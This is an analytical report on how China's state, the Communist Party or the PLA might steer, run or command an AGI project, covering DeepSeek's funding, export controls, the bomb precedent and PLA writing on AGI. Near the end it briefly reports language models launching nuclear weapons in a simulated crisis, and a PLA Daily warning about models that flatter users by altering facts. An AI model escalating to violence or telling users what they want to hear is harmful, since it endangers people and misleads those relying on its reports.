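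**Investment.** The state usually stays a minority shareholder. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng, 2025) finds that the state leaves the board's powers alone and influences companies less directly, and that local governments rely more on financial support than on commands to bring companies into line. State money matters more when other funding is scarce. Fortune (2026) puts Chinese AI deals at $10 billion to $11 billion a year since 2024, less than half the 2021 peak, with state-backed funds anchoring some of the biggest rounds. In May 2026, China Daily reported that Moonshot had taken money from Beijing and Shanghai state funds and from China Mobile, a state telecoms company.

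**Computing power** may be the state's strongest lever over an AGI project, because no company can train a leading model without it. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, describes the arrangement with an official slogan, "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show". The state plans power stations and data centres together, and since 2022 it has moved computing work to provinces such as Guizhou and Gansu, where land and electricity are cheap. It also guarantees demand for Chinese chips through procurement rules, and Lin adds that it stops companies from buying American chips they could legally import. But the state doesn't own all the machines. Alibaba runs a large cloud business and has reportedly paid for some of its stakes in rival AI companies with cloud credits.

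Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies request that help. An agency could probably use the law to obtain a company's data or a copy of its weights without the public hearing of it. The law also requires the agencies to respect people's lawful rights, but there is no public case of a Chinese company refusing a request and winning in court. Because the law concerns intelligence work, it would be an odd basis for telling a company what to research.

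After DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, officials in its home province of Zhejiang reportedly began screening investors before they could meet its managers, and told headhunters not to approach its staff. Some employees handed in their passports because they had access to information that could count as state secrets. The government also told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. These restrictions weaken Triolo's warning about talent, since researchers without passports can't leave the country. But they can still move to another Chinese company, or stay and do uninspired work.

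### The state's stake in DeepSeek

DeepSeek began as a hedge fund's side project and for years took no outside money. In June 2026 it closed its first funding round, raising more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion). Shortly before the round closed, Lin wrote that the company was being pulled towards the state and expected a state fund to lead the round, but DeepSeek's founder, Liang, led it himself.

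TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026) lists 20 billion yuan from Liang, 10 billion from Tencent and 5 billion from the battery maker CATL. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which the government set up in 2025 with 60 billion yuan, put in 1 billion. The other outside investors had to join a partnership that Liang manages, where they have no votes and can't sell for five years. Only the state fund invested directly and kept its voting rights, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek takes outside money for the first time*.

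The fund has too few votes to pass or block anything. Company registry data in Eastmoney's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) show that it holds about 0.28 per cent of DeepSeek and the investors' partnership about 8.52 per cent. The exception made for the fund shows that Liang, or someone advising him, thought the state should not be treated like Tencent, but not that the state directs the company.

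Angela Zhang, a law professor, offers another explanation in The Wire China. She compares the Chinese government to the owner of a digital platform, who attracts companies with subsidies and then sets the terms on which they deal with each other. She thinks the investment was meant to tie DeepSeek's models to Chinese chips, so that developers who use the models also have a reason to buy the chips. That aim is plausible, but DeepSeek released its V4 models, reportedly adapted for Huawei's Ascend chips, in April, two months before the fund invested. A shortage of American chips, or pressure through other channels, had apparently already led DeepSeek to adapt its models.

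The state's share then grew. In July DeepSeek told investors that it was suspending a second funding round, days after remarks about Chinese and American AI widely attributed to Liang had spread online, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Fan and Li's *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (2026). The round went ahead in October at nearly $16 billion, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions had joined. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) lists China Mobile, China Telecom and an entity under Citic Securities among them. China Mobile supplied about 7.7 per cent of the money in a partnership that holds 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek, giving it an indirect stake of about 1.3 per cent.

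If no other shares changed hands, the outside investors from both rounds now hold about a quarter of DeepSeek, and private companies hold most of that. DeepSeek had raised its fundraising target from 50 billion yuan to about 100 billion because so many investors wanted to take part, so it needs the state's money less than most companies do. It may still need data centres, and Lin thinks it preferred state investors because they can offer them.

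### Manus and the export controls

Founders of Chinese AI start-ups have learned that moving a company abroad might not put it beyond Beijing's reach. Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders, had already moved abroad when Meta, the American owner of Facebook, bought it for $2 billion in December 2025. In April 2026 China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, ordered Meta to unwind the purchase. According to Lin, Beijing had never before used its security review of foreign investment to undo a completed deal. The authorities also began investigating whether Manus and other start-ups that had left China had broken export control laws.

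In June and early July, Commerce Ministry officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (which calls itself Z.ai abroad) to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report based on three unnamed sources, says the officials also discussed placing new limits on who could fund AI start-ups and treating the theft or leak of AI technology as a national security offence. Later in July, TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that the consultations also covered training data and chip designs.

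At a roundtable in May, some Chinese lawyers had already proposed a three-tier system. Developers would need a simple filing for basic open-source tools and a security review for more advanced ones. They would have to keep the most sensitive models inside China or not release them at all.

A formal proposal for new export controls followed on 16 October. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), columnist Catherine Thorbecke writes that the proposal came as a surprise and raised fears that Beijing might cut off the open models that many foreign start-ups and research institutions depend on. She concludes that Beijing is allowing access to the models for now while making clear that it can end it.

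China already keeps a catalogue of controlled technologies. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* explains that companies may not export what the catalogue prohibits, need a licence for what it restricts, and may export anything else once they register the contract. If Beijing put the country's most advanced AI models in the restricted group, developers would need a licence to transfer them abroad, and officials could decide case by case.

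Both cases fit the steering argument well. Officials used an investment review and export controls to keep technology in the country, without taking a stake in any company. They also asked the companies first. But these measures block transactions rather than direct what laboratories build.

### When Beijing would go further

Triolo lists five conditions under which Beijing would consider harder measures. The right-hand column is an assessment from public evidence and is not his.

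| Condition | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| One laboratory or model becomes indispensable while its owner resists state guidance, especially on military, security or social matters | DeepSeek is becoming central, but no leading laboratory has openly refused the state |
| A major safety or political incident, such as serious cyber misuse, help with biological weapons or widespread unrest | None on this scale is public |
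| War or acute crisis over Taiwan or with the United States, or sanctions that threaten computing power | No war; American chip controls already restrict computing power |
| American or allied laboratories cross a dangerous threshold while China depends on private firms with other aims | The closest to being met |
| The state loses control of computing power, for example through offshore data centres or foreign capital | Beijing tightened its rules on overseas deals in June 2026 |

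The fourth condition is close to being met because of Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software flaws and has been released only to selected organisations. Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use it against China. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the cybersecurity company 360, has said publicly that China needs its own Mythos, though a private company could supply that better model.

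Even if a condition were met, Triolo does not expect Beijing to begin by confiscating shares. He expects it to choose from seven lesser steps:

- tighter licensing
- more party and state officials inside the company
- compulsory government access to models
- state control over who gets computing power
- partnerships with state-owned firms or national laboratories
- limits on overseas access
- direct administrative instructions

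Formal nationalisation would come only if these failed, or if one company became both central and unmanageable.

Beijing has already taken some of the steps on this list. It has proposed new export controls, and state telecoms companies have bought stakes in two of the leading laboratories. These steps came without a war, a disaster or a rebellious founder. The five conditions are therefore a poor guide to when Beijing will tighten its control, though they may still indicate fairly well when it would change the companies' ownership.

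### State-run in all but name?

Many American analysts would say this distinction makes no practical difference, because a company that can't refuse the state is run by the state, whoever owns its shares. They can point to Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, who publicly criticised China's financial regulators in 2020. A month later Beijing cancelled the $37 billion share sale of Ant, his payments company, and it later fined Alibaba $2.75 billion. After that, officials seldom need to give an order. When DeepSeek suspended its fundraising over the summer, Liang may have been following an instruction, guessing at one, or waiting for the fuss to pass. Outsiders usually can't tell these apart, and the difference may not matter to the question of who is in command.

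Triolo accepts that there is some truth in this, but replies that forcing a company to cooperate does not guarantee frontier results. An official can order a laboratory to hand over or withdraw an existing model. It is harder to order a better model than anyone has yet built, because the official does not know how to build it and cannot tell whether the researchers are really trying.

Companies also get their way more often than the objection implies. In 2023 Baidu lobbied quietly against the draft rules on generative AI, scholars criticised them in print, and the regulator dropped much of what they disliked. Carnegie Endowment (2024) traces two earlier sets of Chinese AI rules to a similar mixture of mid-level officials, academics and company researchers. *New Book Challenges Assumptions on Digital Governance in China* (Hendrix, 2026) covers a book by the political scientists Daniela Stockmann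 and Ting Luo, who describe Tencent and Alibaba as essential partners of the state. These examples all concern general rules, where a government has room to bargain, so they offer little evidence about what would happen under a direct order from Xi.

Chinese state agencies also have different priorities, whereas the objection depends on the state acting as a single owner with a single plan. The Cyberspace Administration cares most about what people read. The planning commission cares about growth, and it gained influence over AI policy after 2022, when the economy was weak. The Commerce Ministry is now trying to keep technology in China, while many Chinese laboratories depend on giving it away abroad.

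Local governments have their own aims. Lin counts more than thirty provincial governments that back rival AI companies, including some based in other provinces. Anhui's development plan cites competition with other regions as its reason for investing, and Liaoning wants an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. A company that displeases one part of the state can often find support from another, so it has some room to refuse official demands as long as the top leaders aren't paying attention.

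The reply is itself weakest when applied to AGI, because it assumes that progress will keep depending on talented people who are willing to cooperate. Triolo himself discusses an Anthropic essay on models that are coming closer to improving themselves. If AI systems did most of the research, a government that seized a laboratory would need far fewer cooperative researchers. A takeover would become easier just as the laboratory became more valuable. The prediction that Beijing would steer companies rather than seize them is therefore more plausible for the years before AGI than for the months around it.

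### The six decisions under steering

| Decision | Who takes it | How the state can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the aims and pays | The founder, with mostly private investors | State funds, subsidies, the Five-Year Plan |
| Who holds the weights | The company, plus anyone who downloads a published model, including the PLA | A demand for a copy; export controls |
| Who allocates computing power | Private cloud companies and state data centres | Control of chip imports, electricity and state-owned machines |
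| Who approves training and release | The company approves training; the internet regulator must accept a public service | A refused filing; export controls, if Beijing adopts the October proposal |
| Who orders use | The company and its customers | Procurement; the National Intelligence Law; requisition in wartime |
| Who can stop the system | The company; the regulator, for a public service | Cutting off computing power; an order to the company |

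The state could intervene in every row of the table, but in most of them the company acts first. The state's position is weakest in training. No public rule requires a company to ask permission before it trains a more powerful model for its own use, so officials might learn of an AGI only if its makers, a party member or a state investor told them. Officials would then have to agree on what to do. If the internet regulator wanted the model shut down and the planning commission wanted it used in factories, neither could overrule the other, and the party's top leaders would have to decide.

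## The case that the party would run a central AGI project

Some analysts think China's top leaders will not wait for a company to build AGI, because they already treat it as their own project. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson 2025), a Jamestown Foundation study, calls AGI a top priority of a planning system that the party is centralising. Johnson argues that the leadership is pursuing both widespread use of AI, which brings growth and legitimacy, and breakthroughs in the most advanced models, which free China from depending on foreigners. He therefore rejects as a false choice the more common view that Beijing wants AI in factories and hospitals and leaves AGI to Silicon Valley.

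Johnson describes ministries, elite laboratories and companies all working towards goals the party sets, but he does not predict a single national laboratory. Besides his evidence of intent, the case for a central project therefore needs a body able to run the project and some reason to think the party can manage such projects well.

### Money, orders and wording

Johnson's evidence begins with the State Council's AI development plan of July 2017, whose definition of new-generation AI he quotes as including "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". He later writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of naming AGI, although the Chinese phrase he quoted contains the term. These statements are consistent only if the term named a research topic and not yet a goal.

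The Carnegie Endowment finds that the 2017 plan redirected an existing network of state venture funds towards AI, while the science ministry coordinated the work. But the leaders at the time thought of AI mainly as surveillance cameras, speech recognition and factory automation, so this spending is little evidence of whether the party would run a central AGI project.

In October 2018 Xi led a Politburo study session on AI and urged scientists to enter the field's "uncharted zones". Johnson concedes that Xi didn't use the term AGI, but argues that Xi's programme presupposed it. Officials learn from study sessions what the general secretary cares about, which can matter a good deal to their careers. But nothing Johnson quotes from this session set a budget or a deadline, and he dates Xi's next major intervention on AI to April 2025, which is a long gap for a top priority.

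The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) is better evidence, because it has staff and official backers. The city of Beijing founded it in 2020, with support from the science and education ministries, to build agents with core human mental abilities. Its director, Zhu Songchun, returned from the United States to set it up. A brochure from the 2026 World Robot Conference lists later developments, including a state key laboratory shared with Peking University and a training programme backed by the education ministry. In 2024 the institute presented Tongtong, an artificial little girl that it calls the world's first general intelligent agent.

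The state has funded research that it calls AGI, but it has not brought the country's strongest AI developers into that work. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a study for the Center for a New American Security, assesses China's seven leading AI developers, all of which are companies.

Local governments have spent money too. In May 2023 Beijing's city government published measures to pool computing power, build open training data and explore "new paths toward AGI". That December Anhui co-hosted a national competition with more than 300 teams, some of which could win large subsidies if they moved to the province. Inner Mongolia also held a contest, and Shanghai followed in 2025 with a programme covering robots, scientific AI and brain-inspired systems.

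These programmes come with real orders and funds, but they spread the money across rival provinces, and the competitions in Anhui and Inner Mongolia were for AI applications. A newer local plan looks even less like a race to AGI. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) sets a target of an AI industry worth more than 250 billion yuan by 2030.

Johnson's last major item is AI Plus, the State Council's August 2025 plan for spreading AI through the economy, which contains the firmest orders of any document he cites. The plan sets targets for the uptake of new AI devices, agents and similar applications to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Johnson reads this as making "applied AGI" a national benchmark. But the targets measure how many people use AI, and a country could meet them with models well short of AGI. He also reads too much into a June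 2025 meeting at the industry ministry, which discussed "general large models". In Chinese policy that phrase distinguishes an all-purpose model from one built for a single industry.

Johnson's documents establish that the state funds some AGI research and badly wants advanced AI, but not that anyone has orders to build an AGI by a certain date.

### One clause in the Five-Year Plan

The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, appeared after Johnson's study and gives his argument some support. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The plan does so in a single clause, which says China will "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence", in the official English of Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development*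 (2026).

Even the translation is open to dispute, because the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI". That phrase describes a tool's range of uses rather than how closely it matches a human mind. The writer Johanna Costigan prefers this reading in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan. She also points out that the government's 2026 work report, which sets out the year's tasks, does not mention AGI. Xinhua's translation, "artificial general intelligence", carries some weight because Xinhua is a state agency, but officials reading the Chinese can take the term either way.

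A participant in an online discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, argues that the clause matters because provincial leaders' promotions usually depend on the priorities in a Five-Year Plan. That gives officials a strong reason to meet measurable targets, but a governor's progress in exploring a path seems hard to measure.

Other parts of the plan would be more useful to a central project. It calls for feasibility studies of extremely large computing clusters, which could one day give a state laboratory more computing power than any private company has. Its brain science section also calls for a brain-inspired general intelligence system. But the translator Ben Murphy notes in the DigiChina collection that the plan also gives leading companies more freedom to choose their technical methods and partners on state-funded projects. A government preparing to take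 over AGI research would have little reason to give more freedom to the companies doing it.

### The commission that would be in charge

A central project would probably fall to the Central Science and Technology Commission, a party body created in March 2023. The CCP Central Committee and State Council's *Plan for the Reform of Party and State Institutions* (2023) gives the commission responsibility for deciding on national strategic tasks and major research projects, planning the network of national laboratories, and coordinating civilian with military technology. An AGI project would fit under any of these responsibilities.

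The commission replaced several coordinating groups, most of them under the State Council. Naughton, Cheung and colleagues (2023), in *Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System*, see this as the party taking the overall design of science policy away from the State Council. Unlike the old groups, the commission can issue binding documents in its own name. It can also allocate funds. According to MacroPolo's *The Technocracy* (2024), the commission has already made the industry and environment ministries accept its oversight of centrally funded research projects. But MacroPolo doubts that the many laboratories, companies and local governments involved will follow instructions faithfully.

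The whole science ministry serves as the commission's office. In the same reform, the ministry gave up managing research projects directly, on the principle of "separating athletes from referees". The commission and its office would therefore pick a lead organisation, set it a target and find it partners, rather than train a model themselves.

Naughton and colleagues describe a consortium of 21 organisations working on gallium nitride, a material for high-power chips. It was led by a centre that belongs to China Electronics Technology Group, the state radar maker that also sells AI to the PLA. Only two of the 11 companies in the consortium were private. An AGI consortium built the same way would place a state firm above DeepSeek and Alibaba, which know far more about training models. The commission could choose a private leader instead, but it would have to trust a founder with a national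 project.

Naughton and colleagues expected Xi to chair the commission himself. In June 2024 it emerged that Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and member of the Politburo Standing Committee, was the head. Ding began his career at a materials research institute in Shanghai and later served as Xi's chief of staff. In *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology body*, Zheng takes the appointment as a sign that Xi was delegating more. Ding was still speaking for the leadership on science in July 2026, when he told members of China's two national academies to use the system for mobilising resources nationwide, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses implementation of sci-tech policies for greater self-reliance* (2026).

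Ding's appointment limits what the science commission can do with the army, because he has no seat on the CMC and so may not handle military affairs. Naughton and colleagues expected officers to sit on the science commission, but thought military projects would stay with the military-civil fusion commission created in 2017 and a weapons group led by the CMC chairman. Ding could ask the PLA for data, engineers or a test site, but if the generals refused, he would have to take the matter to Xi.

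### The bomb as a precedent

The party has successfully run a secret national technology project before. China began developing nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles in the late 1950s, with Soviet help that soon ended. In 1962, after the break with Moscow, the party created a Central Special Commission to complete the work. Premier Zhou Enlai led the commission and reported to Mao and the Politburo Standing Committee.

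The commission existed because no ministry could build a bomb alone. One ministry mined uranium and designed the weapon, while others made the chemicals, metals and instruments or ran the railways. A minister who lacked a part could not order a colleague to make it, but Zhou could, because as premier he was the ministers' superior. The commission was also a party organ, so its decisions bound them as party members. Besides Zhou, it had seven vice-premiers and seven officials of ministerial rank. One of the vice-premiers, Luo Ruiqing, was also the army's chief of staff, so decisions reached the PLA through the commission, as they did the factories. Naughton and colleagues estimate that the commission's reach extended to 26 ministries and 900 separate organisations.

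It also listened to scientists, who had regular working contact with the leaders. China tested an atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, and launched its first satellite in April 1970.

By then the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against supposed enemies inside the party and society, had reached the laboratories. In June 1968 members of a faction at the missile ministry beat to death Yao Tongbin, a leading specialist in rocket materials. Zhao Jiuzhang, who had led the early planning of the satellite, killed himself that October after months of persecution. After Yao's murder, Zhou had officials draw up a list of important scientists to protect. The programme survived, but its people depended on Zhou for their safety, and he could not restrain the campaign because it was Mao's.

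An AGI project would have the same weakness. Ding probably couldn't protect its researchers from Xi, even if he could protect them from a hostile ministry.

### One customer and no market

The state set the goal of the bomb project, paid for the work and was the only customer, and the scientists had no other employer to go to. Chinese AI companies sell to millions of customers, whose money and feedback help improve the next model. A central project that pulled the best researchers out of these companies would hurt the businesses that trained them.

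Zhou's scientists also knew a bomb was possible, because other countries had built one, and a test would show at once whether theirs worked. Nobody can be as sure what an AGI requires or how to tell when it is finished. Naughton and colleagues note that China's earlier mobilisations relied heavily on absorbing and copying foreign technology. They also quote Li Zhe, a researcher at a Chinese science-policy academy, who thinks the national mobilisation system is generally unsuitable for products that compete in a market or for open-ended basic research. AGI work currently involves a good deal of both.

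The precedent would fit better if an American company built an AGI first. Chinese researchers would then know it could be done and might have the AGI's outputs to study, so their task would look more like the one Zhou's commission faced in 1962. Scarcity could also favour a central project. If American controls kept advanced chips rare, as uranium was in the 1960s, a party commission could pool the chips that competing companies would otherwise keep for themselves.

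### Plans for wide use

The main objection to the central-project view is that China's published plans set other goals. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes officials as intent on spreading AI through every level of the economy in forms they can monitor and steer. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that official policy and the industry's own constraints have led Chinese developers to compete along other lines of progress. The AI Plus targets are based on numbers of users. Charles Sun, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, writes that the state shapes companies' incentives without telling them which models to build.

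Ding's public remarks are consistent with this. In October 2026 he discussed AI with the foreign executives and academics who advise Tsinghua University's business school, and spoke of developing, applying and governing it for the benefit of all humanity (Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026)).

Defenders of the central-project view can reply that a secret project would not appear in a published plan. Zhou's commission worked in secret, and the government still treats the details of its technology consortia as classified. But secrecy could explain any lack of evidence, so it can't count in the theory's favour. An AGI project on the largest scale would also need a lot of chips and electricity, and well-known researchers would have to leave their companies. Outsiders would probably notice some of that.

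Wide use of AI may also be harder to separate from AGI research than the objection implies. CSET's *China's Embodied AI* finds that China supports AI in robots and drones partly as a route to AGI. If that route works, filling factories with robots would also help collect the experience that a general intelligence would learn from.

The strongest reply is that plans can change quickly after a shock from abroad. Naughton and colleagues count three earlier occasions when the leadership set up a top-level technology body in response to a foreign threat: the break with Moscow, the Western sanctions of 1989 and the American bombing of China's Belgrade embassy in May 1999. After the bombing, Jiang Zemin ordered a crash weapons programme and created a group to run it, which the CMC chairman still leads.

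ChatGPT was also a shock, but Beijing responded by relaxing its rules and letting the companies catch up. The difference may be that Chinese leaders saw ChatGPT mainly as a commercial and technological setback, while the earlier shocks threatened the country's security. An American model that could break into Chinese military networks would also threaten security. Beijing is already worried about Anthropic's Mythos, yet its known response has been to consider export controls and closer supervision of companies. A central project remains more likely after a frightening American success than before one, and the science commission could start it without creating a new body.

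### The six decisions under a central project

No such project is known to exist, so the table infers the answers from the commission's mandate and from Zhou's precedent.

| Decision | Who would take it | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the aims and pays | The Politburo Standing Committee, on the commission's advice; the central budget pays | Whether companies would have to contribute |
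| Who holds the weights | The lead organisation, probably a national laboratory or state firm | Whether partner companies and the PLA would get copies |
| Who allocates computing power | The commission, through state data centres | Whether private cloud companies would give up their best chips |
| Who approves training and release | The commission for training; the top leaders for release | Whether officials could judge the risks of a training run |
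| Who orders use | The party leadership for civilian use; the CMC for military use | Who decides when a use is both |
| Who can stop the system | The commission, by cutting off funds and machines; Xi, by a direct order | Whether anyone outside the army could stop a copy held by the PLA |

Under this arrangement, a few party leaders would make nearly every decision that company founders make under steering. The project would also be tied to those leaders' careers. Zhou led his commission for more than a decade, but the party will choose a new Standing Committee at its 2027 congress. If Ding changed jobs then, an AGI project that began today would have a new head within about a year.

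## The case that the army would command it

The army could start an AGI project without asking Ding Xuexiang, whose science commission would have to ask the army for help with one. The army has its own budget and universities, and long experience of running secret programmes. Few writers argue outright that the PLA would command a Chinese AGI effort, so this section assembles the strongest case from precedents, official announcements and what Chinese officers publish.

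### Astronauts under the equipment department

The China Manned Space Agency runs China's astronaut flights, rather than the National Space Administration, the country's counterpart to NASA. The Strategist's *Many Chinese military arrests touch on crewed spaceflight agency* (2024) places the agency under the CMC's equipment department, which develops and buys the army's weapons. Li Shangfu, who later became defence minister, headed both the department and the agency from 2017 to 2022. Orders therefore ran from the CMC to Li, and from him to the companies and institutes that built the spacecraft.

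Many of those suppliers are represented on the agency's governing committee. Its deputy heads have included the equipment department's deputy director and the chiefs of the state companies that make rockets, missiles and military electronics. A director who is short of a part can raise it with the supplier's chief at his own committee. The head of the equipment department can do this because he is the suppliers' main customer, while Zhou Enlai could do it for the bomb because he was premier.

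The programme has lasted more than thirty years and still works. *Launch of Shenzhou-24 crewed spaceship a complete success* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that two Chinese astronauts and a Pakistani colleague took off for China's space station on 25 November 2026. The programme may also be growing. *China Unifies Crewed Lunar and Robotic Moon Programs* (Tianjiangshuo, 2026) reports that the agency announced in May that it would manage the robotic Moon probes as well as the crewed landing. If this report from a small specialist site is right, the leadership has put the army's agency in charge of all China's Moon missions.

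The launches continued despite corruption. By August 2024 the authorities had arrested four members of the governing committee, including Li. An army-run project can apparently continue after losing its leaders if the engineers below them stay in their jobs.

The weak point of the comparison is that the army would not already know most of its AI suppliers. When the programme began in the early 1990s, China's rocket specialists already worked for the state's missile makers, which the army was used to dealing with.

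### How an order reaches a missile

Most PLA units would take their wartime orders from a theatre command. Nuclear missile units take theirs from the CMC, which has commanded them directly since 1967. Cunningham (2019), in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People’s Republic of China*, reconstructs the procedure from Chinese officers' textbooks and histories:

1. The CMC and the Politburo Standing Committee order a higher state of alert.
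2. A central depot inside a mountain in Shaanxi province sends warheads to the missile units, which in peacetime keep their missiles without them.
3. The same two bodies authorise a launch. Their order probably goes through the CMC's Joint Operations Command Centre to the Rocket Force's headquarters in Beijing.
4. Headquarters passes it down through the missile base, brigade and battalion to the launch company. It can also skip levels by using an automated network.

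Specialists distinguish negative control, which stops anyone from firing a weapon without permission, from positive control, which makes sure it fires when leaders order it. Chinese leaders have consistently put negative control first. They kept warheads and missiles apart even after technical locks had probably made this unnecessary, and even though it makes the force easier to destroy in a surprise attack. Cunningham found no evidence that they had given officers advance permission to fire if Beijing were destroyed. The separation of warheads and missiles may be less strict today, because China has since built large fields of missile silos, and a missile in a silo cannot fire quickly unless its warhead is already attached.

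An AGI programme could use the same arrangement. One unit would keep the weights, another would run the computers, and neither could start the model until the leaders agreed. But a warhead remains useful after years in storage, while an idle model produces nothing and soon falls behind its rivals. Leaders who wanted daily help from an AGI would have to loosen the controls. They would also have to guard against someone copying the model, which is not a problem with warheads.

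China's generals look after its nuclear weapons, but the CMC chairman and a Standing Committee of civilians decide whether to use them. If the army held an AGI in the same way, the generals would have custody of it but would not control it.

### Candidates inside the PLA

On 19 April 2024 Xi abolished the Strategic Support Force, a service for space, cyber and information warfare that he had created in 2015. *A Disturbance in the Force* (Dahm, 2024) puts its size at 200,000 to 250,000 people. Its main parts became three forces directly under the CMC: the Aerospace Force, the Cyberspace Force and the Information Support Force. Together with the army's logistics force, these are the PLA's four "arms", according to the official announcement quoted in Mulvaney's *The PLA's New Information Support Force*.

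Xi gave no public reason for undoing his own reform. Wuthnow (2025), in *A New Step in China’s Military Reform*, thinks the old headquarters had become a nuisance because the space and cyber units beneath it still worked separately and it made it harder for Xi to see what sensitive programmes were doing. It may also have failed to warn him about the balloon that the United States shot down in February 2023. Asia Society analysts also think he wanted closer control by the CMC. If so, Xi removed a layer of command between himself and a sensitive technology because he could not see clearly what was being done with it.

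| Body | What it does | Reports to |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Force | Cyber espionage and attack, electronic warfare, psychological operations against Taiwan | CMC |
| Information Support Force | Military networks and their defence, communications, radio spectrum, data for commanders | CMC |
| CMC Science and Technology Commission | Guides defence research and links the army with industry | CMC |
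| Academy of Military Science, National Defence University, National University of Defence Technology | Doctrine, officer education, weapons and computing research | CMC |

The Cyberspace Force has perhaps the most obvious use for a very capable model. It inherited the old general staff's units for electronic spying and network attack, though a defence ministry spokesman quoted in EurAsian Times' *China ‘Overhauls’ Its Military As US Secures Indo-Pacific* mentioned only defensive tasks. Members of the force also reportedly visited Zhipu.

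The Information Support Force would be a more natural host. Dahm thinks it probably runs the computer platform that the whole PLA uses for command, and Wuthnow expects it to press for more AI in data processing and decision-making. But both forces rank one level below the theatre commands, so neither could make a theatre commander or the navy hand over computers. A dispute about resources would go up to the CMC.

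The academies have researchers and some experience building very large machines. The National University of Defence Technology built Tianhe-2, the world's fastest supercomputer from 2013 to 2016. Training a leading AI model takes different chips from those used in Tianhe-2, and American export controls have restricted the university's supplies since 2015. Other institutions that work for the army also seem short of chips. *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (Sizov, 2026) reports that at least seven university laboratories that support the armed forces have tried to obtain advanced Nvidia chips.

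No published document gives any of these bodies the task of building AGI. The structure shows only that the CMC could assign the task without creating a new organisation.

### What army writers expect of AGI

The best evidence that people in the PLA have thought about AGI is "Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI", a full-page article in *PLA Daily*, the army's newspaper, on 21 January 2025. Its authors, Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, work at the National Defence University, which trains the PLA's most senior commanders. Hu, who held the rank of major general, designed the army's first large computer wargaming system. The article spells out the Chinese term once and then uses the English letters "AGI", which avoids the ambiguity of the clause in the Five-Year Plan.

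Rong and Hu expect AGI to speed up science itself, not merely improve existing weapons. They also expect it to give autonomous weapons enough speed and numbers to make attack easier than defence. In that case the best defence might be to strike first, which would make war more likely. They grant that AGI could reduce the miscalculations that start wars, but it could also make leaders overconfident, and it would add new uncertainty because nobody has any experience of using it. They also worry that countries that are behind will send immature systems into battle.

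They describe a dilemma about human control without resolving it. An AGI will deter enemies much less if commanders refuse to let it fire weapons, but allowing it to fire means machines will decide who lives and dies. They mention an experiment in which language models playing countries in a simulated crisis sometimes launched nuclear weapons, even from a neutral starting position. They also cite the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who says he knows of no case in which something less intelligent controlled something more intelligent. They still conclude that AI must remain under human control and be "aligned" to human values. They close by advising that AGI be embraced boldly but carefully, and that preparations be made for a surprise attack by an enemy who has it.

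The article falls far short of a policy. *PLA Daily* is the CMC's newspaper, and its editors check that articles fit the party's positions, so the leadership evidently did not mind officers reading this one. But it ran on page seven, in a forum for military debate, as part of a column that had reached more than seventy instalments by 2023. It consists largely of questions, and Rong and Hu do not propose that the army build an AGI or discuss who should command one. Later PLA writing dealt mostly with practical matters, such as how to use DeepSeek's models.

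There is more evidence on the narrower question of who gives orders when AI helps a commander. Jaehwan Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026 (he is not the Singaporean major who wrote about commissars). Articles that gave a human commander the final authority over AI-assisted operations rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, a little faster than AI coverage as a whole, which rose from 967 articles to 2,513. The articles usually argue on professional grounds that only a person can bear responsibility for war. Because Lim counted keywords, his figures measure how often writers repeat this position but cannot show whether officers believe it.

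Some senior officers want AI to have a larger role. According to Sizov, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the Army Engineering University, wrote in *China Military Science* in 2026 that algorithms should produce the best plans and AI should automate decisions in real time. With such a system, a commander could formally keep the final authority but have only seconds to use it.

In June 2026, *PLA Daily* also published a warning about models that alter facts to suit their users' biases (Liu, 2026, *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*). The army should already be familiar with this danger, because its officers have good reason to tell superiors what they want to hear.

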